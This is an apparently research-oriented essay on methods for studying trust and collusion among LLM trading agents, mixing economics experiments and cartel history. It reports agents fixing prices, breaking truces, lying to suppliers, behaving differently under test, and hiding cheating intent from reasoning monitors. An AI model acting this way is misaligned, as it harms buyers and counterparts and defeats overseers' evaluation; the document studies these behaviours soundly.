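Language models can also interpret strategies written in ordinary prose. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies for deciding whether to share a sum of money or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and made each decision. The winning strategy shared with any strategy that would share with it, and the one that always kept the money came last. The payoffs strongly favoured cooperation, since receiving one share made up for giving about five.

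Because Claude applied every strategy as written, no player could promise to share and then refuse. But a real seller could show buyers an honest prompt while running a different one. Even a genuine prompt doesn't determine an LLM agent's behavior the way code determines a simple program's, so at best the buyer learns how likely the seller is to be honest. Readable code could also strengthen cartels. If each water seller had submitted a program that charged $2.15 only when the others' programs did the same, Sol could not have undercut them by surprise.

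### Does conduct in a simulation carry over?

Agents that recognise a simulation may think they are playing a different game from the one the researcher designed. Suppose a seller would give up to $5 to avoid deceiving a real person but doesn't mind deceiving a simulated one. If it thinks the buyer has a probability *s* of being simulated, it will cheat for an extra $2 when 5(1 − *s*) is less than 2, which means *s* is above 60%. A more realistic simulation would make this seller more honest, but it would make a seller less honest if that seller behaves well only because it suspects a test. So researchers who know only that agents recognise a simulation can't tell whether this makes the agents look better or worse than they are.

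Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. The AI company Emergence is more optimistic about simulation, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Emergence compares short tests to exams and argues that its own simulated world reveals more because it runs for weeks or months and includes live news. A long run does give agents time to build relationships and betray them, but also more time to notice that the world is artificial.

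A more direct approach is to vary how realistic the simulation is and see whether the agents behave differently. Researchers should also check whether models that are more honest in simulation are more honest in real trade. If they are, simulations can help a business choose between agents even when the simulated rate of cheating is wrong. The real online shops described earlier have made too few sales for this comparison.

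### Is equilibrium still a useful benchmark?

An equilibrium calculation can be useful even if no agent performs it, because it shows what agents in a market can gain from dishonesty. If cheating earns an extra $2 a sale, an operator can discover this by trying different prompts, and users can reinforce the cheating by copying the most profitable sellers. The theory can also show where behavior will be hard to predict. In the mutual fund simulation, the LLM investors disagreed in the range of conditions where the theory predicted that investors might either stay or leave.

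One argument against equilibrium models is that they can miss dangers as well as exaggerate them. GPT-5.1 experts with equal markups had nothing to gain from fraud, so a designer who relied on the theory would have trusted them, but they planned widespread fraud. Even when the theory fits, the fit may be weak evidence for it, because repeated games have so many equilibria and researchers can adjust the preferences they attribute to an agent after seeing how it behaves.

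I find this a convincing reason not to use equilibrium models to forecast what a particular agent will do. It is a much weaker reason to ignore them when designing a market, because a rule that leaves cheating profitable works only if every seller chooses not to cheat. Designers should first make cheating unprofitable, then test the rule on real agents, including some that cheat even when they gain nothing by it.

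## What do controlled experiments add?

To learn whether a rule changes what agents do, researchers have to compare agents with and without the rule while keeping everything else the same. Experimental economists and psychologists have long done this with people, and much of what they know about trust comes from one simple game.

### The trust game

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) gave $10 to each person in 32 pairs. The first player in each pair could send some or all of the money to the second, an anonymous stranger in another room. The researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the second player then chose how much to send back. Each pair played once, and not even the researchers could tell who had made which choice.

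This design rules out reputation, contracts and punishment as reasons to return the money. A second player who cares only about money will keep everything, so a first player who expects that will send nothing. The pair then finishes with $20 when it could have had $40.

But 30 of the 32 first players sent something. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) reports that first players sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, a loss of about 50 cents. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that many later studies also found that trusting loses money. Second players varied widely. Among the 28 whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent, according to EconPort's teaching summary *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

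Berg and colleagues then showed a new group the first group's results. First players sent about the same as before, $5.36, but got back $6.46. With only 28 pairs, this is weak evidence that second players became more trustworthy.

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. People sent less when their payment depended on a random draw or when they played against a simulated partner. Second players returned less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the researchers multiplied the money by a smaller number. Hiding choices from the researchers made no significant difference. *Cultures of kindness* (Mislin and Johnson, 2023), a related analysis of 84 games, attributed about 40% of the variation in trust to differences in how researchers ran the game. So if a language model in one study sends less than people did in another,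 differences in procedure may explain the gap.

### Separating trust from generosity

A generous person might send money without expecting any back, so sending it doesn't prove trust. The second player may also return money simply because they want to share, rather than to repay trust. Cox separated these motives by running two control games alongside the full game, with different people in each.

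| Game | Average sent | Average returned |
|---|---|---|
| Full game | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Second player can't return anything | $3.63 | – |
| First player makes no choice | – | $2.06 |

In the game where the first player made no choice, Cox gave pairs the amounts that had resulted from decisions in the full game, but didn't tell them where the amounts came from.

People sent $3.63 even when the recipient could not send anything back, so generosity could explain about 61% of what they sent in the full game. The other $2.34 is evidence of trust, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. Second players gave $2.06 to people who had done nothing for them, and $2.88 more than that to people who had chosen to trust them.

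The evidence that second players were repaying trust is weaker. Cox found a significant difference in average returns, but no clear difference in a test that compared the whole spread of returns. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment online with Americans. First players again sent less when nothing could come back, but second players returned about as much whether or not their partner had chosen to trust them.

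A referee of Cox's paper objected that the three games may bring different ideas of fairness to mind, in which case the differences between their results don't measure trust. This objection is stronger for language models, because their training data probably includes writing about the trust game and the dictator game (economists' name for both controls), and they may reproduce what was written about each.

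The same controls would work in the seller-and-buyer game. Buyers in TruthMarketTwin bought everything, which looks like trust. A researcher could offer some buyers a unit for $8 and tell them it is low quality. A buyer that still pays is being generous or careless, since it knows it will lose $4. To test the sellers, the platform could place some orders automatically. If sellers deliver high quality just as often on these orders, they are not reciprocating trust, because these buyers never chose to trust them.

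Generosity also costs much less in this game than in Cox's, where the second player had to give up a dollar to return a dollar. Here, a seller that delivers high quality gives up $2 and makes the buyer $8 better off. A seller that values the buyer's money more than a quarter as much as its own would therefore be honest even in a single sale.

### What language models do in the trust game

In an early experiment, Xie and colleagues (2024) had language models play the trust game as invented people, and reported that GPT-4 behaved much as people do. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that models in the first player's role mostly sent nothing, everything or a simple fraction such as a half or a fifth. Human players made similar choices in Cox's full game, where 26 of the 32 first players sent nothing, exactly half or everything. Averages can obscure this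 pattern, because a model that sends $10 half the time and nothing otherwise has the same average as one that always sends $5.

More recent models seem to trust a partner they will deal with only once less than people do. In a single round of Tewolde and colleagues' trust game, models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 9% of the possible gains. Pairs of people achieved 52% in Berg and colleagues' experiment and 60% in Cox's, though the payoffs and instructions differed.

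With repetition, the models achieved 89%. But repetition both gives players future payoffs to protect and lets them see how their partner has behaved. To separate these effects, a researcher could tell the models that the game will continue but hide their partner's past moves.

### Tools for finding causes

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so any difference should come from the rule being tested or from chance. In Project Deal, Anthropic assigned models at random. It also compared each person's results across the two mixed runs, so the comparison could not be distorted by some people having more desirable things to sell.

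But randomly assigning models within one market shows which model does better against the other, not what would happen if everyone switched to the better one. Sales by Opus agents to Haiku agents averaged $24.18, while sales between Opus agents averaged $18.63. The items differed, but the gap suggests that Opus sellers would lose some of their advantage if every buyer had Opus too. To measure how a model or a rule affects a whole market, researchers have to randomly assign whole markets to different models or rules.

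Controlled experiments also have to change one rule at a time. The warrant experiment in TruthMarketTwin changed two things at once, the payoffs and the wording of the instructions.

The strategy method asks players how they would respond to each possible move by the other player. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses one question of this kind, telling a model that an investor's $50 has grown to $150 and asking how much to return. Repeating the question for every possible investment would reveal the model's whole plan. People's answers to a long list of questions can influence one another, but researchers can put each question to a fresh copy of a model. They could ask Opus 5 what it would charge if a competitor cut its price from $2.15 to $2.14, $2.00 or $1.60, to learn how it would punish price cuts that rarely happen. Agents may not do what they say, so researchers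 should also stage some of these cuts in real games.

Belief elicitation measures the expectation that trust depends on by asking players how likely they think a partner is to be honest. In a single round of the seller-and-buyer game, a buyer that pays $8 but believes the seller has only a 30% chance of being honest is not trusting the seller in Coleman's sense. To encourage accurate answers, researchers can pay a player 1 − (*r* − *x*)², where *r* is the probability it reports and *x* is 1 if the seller proves honest and 0 if not. A buyer that believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 0.79 by saying so and only 0.70 by claiming to be certain the seller is honest. It's unclear whether such a reward motivates a language model, and being asked may make the buyer more careful. Researchers should therefore question a copy of the buyer and let the original trade without being asked.

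*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) studies whether agents playing human characters act on the beliefs they state. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses a less direct method, a chain of trust-game questions in which each answer helps set the next. After enough steps, the answers no longer depend on the starting point and reflect the model's assumptions before it received any evidence.

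Comprehension checks help identify players who have misunderstood the game. Cox used a questionnaire for this. A researcher could ask a buyer agent to calculate its payoff from each outcome, or offer it a guaranteed high-quality unit for $3. A buyer that refuses to pay $3 for a unit worth $12 has probably misunderstood the game, so its other refusals are weak evidence of distrust.

Neutral role names avoid suggesting how players should behave. Cox called his players "group X" and "group Y". *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* calls its players "Investor" and "Banker", which may lead a model to repay because bankers are expected to. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) refers only to "another player", but its instructions mention twice that this player may return money, which could also encourage a model to send more. Realistic labels are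 better for predicting what a deployed agent will do, because a real sales agent is told that it is selling.

Preregistration means publishing the planned comparison before collecting data. For example, *Revisiting Trust and Reciprocity* (2023) registered its replication of Cox's experiment eleven days before the planned start. Preregistration is especially useful with language models because trying another prompt is so easy. If a researcher tests twenty prompts that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level.

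### Cartels in six games out of six, then in none of four

Claude Opus 5 colluded, or tried to, in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten games involve collusion or an attempt at it, and only one of them picks all six of Opus 5's games. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a probability of 1/210, or about 0.005, for this split if the two sets of games differed only by chance.

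This result is strong for so few games. Even if this were the most striking of ten such comparisons and the only one reported, the usual correction would multiply the probability by ten, leaving it just under 0.05. But the test doesn't show how often either model colludes. A model that colludes in half of its games would still have about a 6% chance of not colluding in any of four games.

Nor can the test show that the model caused the difference, because the opponents changed too.

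| | Against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | Against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Collusion in 6 of 6 games | No games reported |
| Opus 5.5 | No games reported | Collusion in 0 of 4 games |

GPT-5.6 Sol started the first cartel in Opus 5's games, whereas neither of Opus 5.5's opponents colluded. If the opponents had been swapped, Opus 5 might have had nobody to collude with, and Opus 5.5 might have agreed to collude after repeated invitations. I think the model probably explains part of the difference, because a lack of willing partners doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times. But that is a judgement about Opus 5.5's reasoning, and the 1/210 figure provides no further support for it.

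### What counts as one observation?

Decisions within a run influence one another, so thirty rejections across four games are weaker evidence than thirty independent rejections would be. An agent that rejects a cartel in March may still have that decision in its notes in April, and its competitors may stop proposing one.

The formula used earlier for correlated forecasters shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher codes 100 messages in each of six games, and messages from the same game have a correlation of 0.3. Each game is worth about 3.3 independent messages, so the 600 messages are worth about 20. Coding 1,000 messages per game would barely help, but running six more games would double the evidence. Anthropic handled a similar problem in Project Deal by treating each person's items as a cluster when calculating margins of error.

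Repeating a run doesn't always produce new evidence either. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* uses a temperature of 0.05 to make its results repeatable. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at this low setting the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer, so a hundred runs of it provide little more evidence than one. Repeated runs with Opus 5 also provide evidence only about Opus 5, not about language models in general.

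Counts of misconduct should also be adjusted for opportunity. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. But if Opus 5 had made 44 truces and Kimi K3 only two, Opus 5 would have broken a quarter of its truces and Kimi K3 half. Even these shares could mislead, because if one seller breaks a truce on the first day, the others have no chance to break it. A fairer measure divides each seller's betrayals by the number of days on which it was in a truce that everyone else was still keeping. If Opus 5 had spent 550 such days and Kimi K3 ten, the rates would be one betrayal every 50 days for Opus 5 and one every ten for Kimi K3.

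### An experiment that separates the model from its opponents

Running the games missing from the table above would do much to settle whether Opus 5.5 really colludes less. Researchers should run new games for all four combinations, with the same instructions and version of the simulation. They should also define collusion in advance. Andon Labs counts games in which a model "proposed or joined" a cartel, so a proposal that everyone ignored would count. A stricter definition would require two sellers to agree on a minimum price and both charge at least that price the next day. Researchers should record both measures, since an agent can try to form a cartel and fail.

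If Opus 5 colludes more than Opus 5.5 against both pairs of opponents, the choice of Claude model matters. If collusion is common against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 whichever Claude model plays, and rare against the other pair, the opponents matter. If collusion appears only when Opus 5 plays against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the cause is the combination, and ranking the models by honesty would not have predicted it.

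Twenty games per combination would detect a fall from 80% to 30% more than four times in five. Andon Labs puts the cost of a simulated year with Opus 5.5 at $476. If an arena game costs about the same per agent, running one Opus 5.5 agent in each of 40 games would cost about $19,000. Ending the games after two months would be cheaper, but would miss any collusion that starts later.

A second experiment could then look for the reason. Two scripted competitors would propose a $2.15 floor in the same words on the same days, and would never break it first. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would receive equal numbers of invitations, so their acceptance rates could be compared. The researchers would randomly assign each game to one of two versions of the simulation, which differ only in whether management fines sellers for fixing prices. If Opus 5 stops colluding when it faces a fine and Opus 5.5 refuses either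 way, the two models differ in how they respond to incentives. If Opus 5.5 refuses every scripted invitation but accepts many from unscripted competitors, the scripted offers were probably too easy to recognise as a test.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Some economists instead use these experiments to learn about people. John Horton, later with co-authors, has argued that a model trained on human writing is an implicit model of people. Researchers can give it a budget and preferences and see what it does, at far less cost than a laboratory study. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) summarises his 2023 work as finding that models resembled people in their preference for the status quo and in how employers respond to a minimum wage.

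Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested the idea on whole markets. They copied a 2009 experiment in which six people repeatedly forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. In one kind of market, high forecasts push the price up, as with shares. If everyone predicts 70, the price is about 69.5. In the other kind, high forecasts push the price down, as when farmers who expect a good price grow too much. The same forecasts then lead to a price of about 50.5. Both markets are stable at a price of 60.

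In the farmers' kind of market, people settled near 60 within about ten rounds, GPT-4 agents within 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 agents within about 25. In the other kind, people and GPT-3.5 agents followed trends and produced large swings, while GPT-4 agents soon settled slightly above 60. In both markets, the models' strategies varied less than people's did.

The resemblance also depended on the settings. GPT-4 agents settled when they could see their last three messages, but never when they could see only their latest reasoning. The researchers illustrate their results with the settings that best matched the human data. Choosing settings this way is reasonable for finding out what a model can reproduce, but it doesn't show that the same settings would predict the results of an experiment not yet run with people. The original experiment may also have been in the models' training data.

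Critics think such matches are too unreliable to justify replacing people with models. Gao and colleagues (2025) urge caution about using models as human surrogates in a *PNAS* paper. They used a game in which players request between 11 and 20 units of money and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. Nearly every approach they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human answers. *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024) had already concluded from earlier studies that there was not yet an established way to use such agents in economic experiments. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also name validation as a key challenge.

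A lack of variety is a serious flaw in a study of trust. In Cox's full game, 9 of the 26 second players who received money returned nothing. A simulation in which every second player returns the human average would match that average but show none of the exploitation. I therefore think models are useful for piloting an experiment or finding confusing instructions, but claims about people still require evidence from human players.

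When an experiment studies the agents themselves, they don't need to behave like people. If a model sends nothing in a trust game where people send half, the difference is a finding about the model, though it would be an error if the model were standing in for a person. Anthropic notes that agents can work for longer than people and take in large amounts of information at once, but are also prone to making things up. Human character profiles, such as those in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), make sense for simulating a society, but they would make a test of a purchasing agent less realistic unless its operator also gives it such a profile.

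An experiment on trading agents should resemble the trade they will do, with the same model, instructions, tools and kinds of counterpart. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* urges researchers to look beyond games limited by what can be done with human subjects, and to study more significant economic cooperation between agents. For example, Berg and colleagues could hardly have asked their volunteers to trade for a year, or returned them to their state before a betrayal to see how they would have acted without it.

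## What do transcripts, networks and case histories add?

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor, undercut it, and then asked management to punish a competitor that followed. Nobody had designed an experiment around this sequence, so researchers have no control group, only the emails, reasoning traces, prices and sales from the run. Historians and sociologists often work from such records, and their methods help researchers avoid finding only what they expected.

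### Turning messages into data

A researcher codes a transcript by sorting its messages into categories that a codebook defines in advance. A codebook for trading agents might begin like this.

| Code | Use it when the message... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | commits the sender to a future act | "I won't sell water below $2.15" |
| Threat | warns of harm if the reader does or doesn't do something | "Cut your price and I'll outlast you" |
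| Lie | states something the sender knew to be false | A buyer invents a competitor's quote |
| Complaint | accuses another agent of wrongdoing | A seller asks management to fine a rival |
| Justification | defends the sender's own conduct | A seller calls a price floor "market stabilization" |

Coders can't apply some codes from the message alone. To recognise a lie, they need to know what information the sender had, and to tell whether a seller kept a promise, they need its sales record. Andon Labs reports, for example, that GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

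Two people should code the same messages independently, because a definition that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance.

Suppose two coders mark which of 100 emails contain threats. Both mark the same 15, neither marks 75, and each marks five that the other doesn't. They agree on 90% of the emails. Each coder marks 20% of the emails, so if both marked at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

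Now suppose the coders look for lies. Both mark the same two emails as containing a lie, neither marks 90 others, and each marks four that the other doesn't. Agreement rises to 92%, but kappa falls to 0.29, because the coders agree on only two of the ten emails that either of them marked. The definition of a lie needs more work, and the coders should test the new version on different emails.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, used two coders to study how people talk when they fix prices. Agreement between the coders (kappa) was 0.81 for statements that a player had been cheated in earlier rounds, 0.62 for promises and 0.40 for remarks about how risky a strategy was.

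Players set prices in two rounds and then changed partners. If both charged a high price in the first round, each earned 60, but a player who undercut the other with a medium price earned 114, so cheating gained 54. In the second round, each earned 120 if both charged high, 90 if both charged medium and 30 if both charged low. A cheat would therefore lose only 30 if the other player carried out a threat to respond with medium prices, but 90 if the threat was low prices.

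When players could chat before the first round, receiving an explicit threat of low prices reduced the chance of cheating by about 26 percentage points. Receiving a promise had no clear effect. Players who made promises cheated less, but Cooper and Kühn don't claim that promising caused this, because a player may have already decided to cooperate before making the promise.

In another version, players could also chat between the rounds. In theory, this should destroy collusion. After a betrayal, both players gain by agreeing to high prices in the second round, so neither should take the original threat seriously. Victims did punish less, and 65% of them still charged the high price, compared with 45% when there was no second chat. Yet collusion was more common and more stable. In the coded messages, victims reproached the cheat in 57% of the conversations that followed cheating, and cheats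 apologised in 48%. Collusion may have held up because reproach was an easy way to punish cheats and people wanted to avoid it. It is unknown whether reproach affects LLM agents in the same way, but a researcher could test this by blocking some complaints at random.

Language models can code far more messages than people can, but their mistakes follow patterns. The model that rated collusion in the auction experiments sometimes counted ordinary agreements between buyers and sellers as collusion. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own summaries above those of others. Two copies of one model may make the same errors, so a high kappa between them is weak evidence that either is right.

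Even an accurate coder can produce misleading totals when misconduct is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emails contain lies, and a model catches 90% of them but flags 5% of honest emails. It will flag 18 lies and 49 honest emails. Researchers should hide the senders' names, have people check a random sample, and use that sample to correct the totals.

### What a reasoning trace proves about intent

A reasoning trace is stronger evidence of what an agent considered than of what caused its behavior, and it is most convincing when other records support it. When Claude Opus 5.5 sent a supplier a false price history, its reasoning described the calculation. The email also fits that account, because Andon Labs found that every price in it was between 78% and 80% of the real one. Faulty memory would have made some prices too high and others too low.

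A reasoning trace that shows no wrongdoing is much weaker evidence than one that does. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with and without hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A selling agent could similarly respond to a competitor's threat without mentioning it in its trace.

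Training can make traces even less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning helped catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. Researchers comparing two trading agents therefore need to know whether developers rewarded or penalised either one for the content of its reasoning during training.

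A trace can also change while the behavior stays the same, as happened when Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced identical copies. The best test of whether a thought affects behavior is to change the thought. Researchers could return to the moment before Opus 5 broke a truce and continue the run fifty times with a sentence about the profit from undercutting and fifty times with that sentence deleted. If betrayals dropped sharply without the sentence, that would suggest it mattered. If they didn't drop, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have the same thought again.

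### How sugar refiners dealt with cheating

Economists rarely see inside a human cartel, but the American sugar industry left an unusually candid record. Fourteen firms with nearly all US cane sugar refining capacity formed the Sugar Institute in December 1927. It operated until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936. Louis Placé, an executive at a mid-sized refinery in Philadelphia, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings in 1929 and 1930 for about six colleagues.

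*Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses these notes to study how the cartel worked. The Institute made secret price cuts easier to detect through its rules, but didn't set prices directly. For instance, refiners had to report sales of damaged sugar, because a firm could give a favoured customer a discount by billing good sugar as damaged. After the Institute began, the refiners' profit margin as a share of the price more than doubled.

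The refiners still cheated, but a single offence outside the South never caused the kind of price war that theory predicts. They usually argued first. In March 1929, one firm accused another of secretly cutting prices by loading barges without charge. The accused firm replied that its terms, "free on board", included loading. Another accusation failed when Placé examined the invoice behind it and concluded that the invoice was probably just part of the seller's bookkeeping.

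When a firm had cheated, it typically confessed, made an excuse or blamed its broker, and then stopped. If it continued, the others usually copied the offence. For example, if a firm gave customers extra time to take delivery, its competitors might do the same. Refiners threatened to abandon the rules altogether only where cheating was widespread, mainly in the South.

The refiners accepted some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model accept some undeserved price wars so that nobody cheats. Genesove and Mullin argue that theory had overlooked how incomplete collusive agreements are. The refiners met weekly partly to decide what their rules meant and to close loopholes. They also warned each other before changing their terms, so that competitors wouldn't mistake the change for an attempt to steal customers.

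The notes give one participant's view, and one cartel can't show how most cartels behave. Genesove and Mullin also concede that when other firms copied an open violation, they may have been adopting a new arrangement rather than punishing the violator. But the notes show that a cartel can raise profits for years without starting a price war every time a member cheats.

The comparison also helps explain why the $2.15 floor failed. Opus 5 matched Sol's price, much as a refiner might have done. Sugar buyers bought a month's supply at a time and, when a firm announced a price cut, waited to see whether other firms would match it, so the cut won few customers. Buyers of bottled water didn't wait, so Sol had already taken a day's sales before Opus 5 responded. Matching the price was therefore a much weaker deterrent than it had been among the refiners.

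A researcher reading the agents' emails in the same way would follow each truce from proposal to collapse and ask four questions.

- Did the seller announce its price cut before making it?
- Did the accuser offer evidence, and did the accused have a chance to answer?
- Did competitors ignore the cut, match it or go further?
- Did the agents disagree about what the truce covered, such as wholesale deals?

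Sol complained to management, which never investigated, whereas the refiners had a forum where an accused firm could clear itself. If agents had such a forum, some truces might survive accidents that now end them. Better enforcement would hurt customers, though, by helping the agents keep prices high.

### A reputation model tested on medieval letters

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders sent goods across the Muslim Mediterranean to agents they could not supervise. Their letters survived in the Geniza, a store of documents in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, used the letters to argue that a "coalition" of traders kept agents honest through reputation.

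In Greif's model, merchants have a selfish reason to avoid an agent who has cheated another merchant. If everyone expects him to find no further work, he has little to lose by cheating again, so hiring him is a bad risk. Likewise, in the seller-and-buyer game, a seller that expects no more customers will cheat the one buyer that still trusts it, so that buyer does better to refuse.

But the opposite expectation also sustains itself. If merchants believe that only the victim will respond, a cheat still has other business to protect, so other merchants have no reason to avoid him. The theory allows both outcomes, so only evidence can show which occurred.

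One letter concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling another trader's money. Merchants elsewhere stopped dealing with him, and he complained that nobody had been repudiated as much as he had. In another case, people who owed money to an accused agent in Tunisia withheld it.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject Greif's interpretation. They argue that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders also used courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but say it was neither exclusive nor clearly defined. On their account, the Maghribis combined reputation and law much as European merchants did.

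In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replies that he never denied the use of courts, but disputes how much they mattered. He argues that his critics misread Abūn's letter by taking *majlis* to mean a court of law, when the word could refer to any gathering place. He also counts at most four legal disputes over agents among all the cases they cite. In one, a merchant waited about ten years before taking his former partner to court.

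The small number of lawsuits doesn't settle the argument, because a court that everyone fears may hear few cases. Greif acknowledges this, so he looks for evidence that would differ between the explanations. If the whole community punished cheats, traders should have shared news about one another's agents, and about 15% of the letters' content does discuss other traders' behavior. Merchants should also have preferred agents who were merchants themselves, because other traders could withhold money owed to an agent who cheated. Among the Maghribis, 71% of traders worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in twelfth-century Genoa, where Greif thinks courts mattered more.

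These figures are good evidence that reputation mattered, but weaker evidence that it mattered more than law. The Genoese records for that period are mostly contracts, which are more likely than letters to reflect legal enforcement. Goldberg (2012), a historian who reconstructed how the traders did business from letters, accounts and court testimony, writes that they used both gossip and legal mechanisms.

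Greif and his critics at least agree that a model can produce the observed behavior without explaining it. The same caution applies to a simulated market in which rated sellers trade honestly. The ratings may keep them honest, but so may their training, their instructions or the threat of penalties. If ratings are responsible, buyers should consult them, even buyers who were not deceived should avoid badly rated sellers, and sellers should become less honest when the ratings are removed. The first two patterns were missing in TruthMarketTwin, where buyers bought everything.

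### Who passes on a warning?

A market model usually specifies what agents know about one another, but not how they came to know it. Stewart Macaulay interviewed business people and lawyers in Wisconsin for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) and found that firms often left contracts vague and rarely settled disputes in court. The firms wanted to keep doing business together, and their employees often knew each other.

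In *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), Mark Granovetter used the term "embeddedness" for the way personal relationships shape economic behavior. He argued that people trust information from their own dealings or a known contact more than a general reputation. He also warned that close relationships create opportunities for fraud such as embezzlement, which depends on the victim's trust.

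Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, applied a similar idea to more than 200 Maghribi letters. She describes clusters of traders within cities, joined by a few ties between cities. Such a network can spread news over long distances even though most traders know only people nearby. The traders also exchanged services. A merchant who asked an agent to sell flax abroad might owe him an introduction to important merchants in return (Harvard Law School, *HLS Private Law Workshop; Lisa Bernstein, Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (Again)*, 2017). Her account shows how reputation might have worked without courts, but again does not prove that it did.

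Researchers can map a market of agents by drawing a link for each trade, message or warning. Suppose ten buyers warn one another about dishonest sellers. They form two groups of five, and each buyer talks to everyone in its own group. Only buyer A, in the first group, and buyer B, in the second, talk to each other across groups.

Betweenness is the share of the shortest paths between other agents that pass through a given agent. In this network, buyer A is on the shortest path for 20 of the 36 pairs of other buyers, or 56%, so it is a broker. Clustering is the share of pairs of an agent's contacts who are in contact with each other. It is 60% for buyer A and 100% for the other four buyers in its group, who form a clique with it.

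If a seller deceives someone in buyer A's group, the warning can reach all ten buyers in three steps, but it never reaches the other group if buyer A doesn't pass it on. If the seller's later customers come equally from groups like these, only half of them would then know about the deception. As calculated earlier, this doubles the discount factor needed to keep the seller honest. A dishonest operator might therefore gain more by controlling one broker than by creating many false reviewers.

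Researchers should keep competition, supply and trust links separate. Opus 5 sold stock to other sellers while competing with them for customers, so it could be central in the supply network without being trusted by anyone. A game with three sellers is too small for most network measures, but Project Deal, with 69 participants and 186 deals, would be large enough for some.

Distrust can also appear to spread when it doesn't. Ten buyers may abandon a seller in the same week because they warned each other, because the seller cheated all of them, or because they run on the same model and interpret the seller's ratings the same way. Randomly delaying some warnings would test the first explanation. If buyers who are warned later also leave later, the warnings probably matter.

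Language models may form clustered networks without being told to. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan had models choose whom to connect with. The models tended to choose well-connected agents, agents similar to themselves and contacts of their existing contacts. In a market, these preferences could create brokers and cliques, and make it harder for an honest newcomer to find its first customer.

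### Is it a norm or just a habit?

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow only if they expect most others to follow it and believe that others think they should. Even if every seller in a market pays refunds, the market may not have a norm of paying them, because sellers who would pay whatever others do or think are following a personal rule.

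Refunds are a better test case than price floors. A seller that keeps to a price floor after its competitors abandon it loses customers, so even a purely selfish seller would respond to what others do. In the vending simulation, customers choose mainly by price, so a refund costs a seller about the same whether or not its competitors pay theirs.

A researcher could show sellers real results selected from earlier games. Some would learn that most sellers paid refunds, and others that few did. Within each group, half would also learn that most sellers thought refunds were owed, and the other half that few thought so.

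| When the seller pays refunds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In all four conditions | A personal rule or habit |
| Whenever most others paid, whatever they thought | Imitation |
| Only when most others paid and thought refunds were owed | A social norm |
| In none | No rule strong enough to outweigh the cost |

The researcher should also ask copies of the seller what they expect, to check whether they believed the information. A language model might instead treat any description of other sellers as a hint about what to do. The researcher could help detect this by telling it that most sellers used blue labels. If it then switches to blue labels, its refunds may also be imitation or obedience.

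In *Do the Right Thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) ran a similar experiment with people. Players divided money after learning what earlier players had done or thought people should do. When the two conflicted, what others had done influenced players more. If agents respond similarly, publishing a code of conduct may do little in a market where they can see competitors breaking it.

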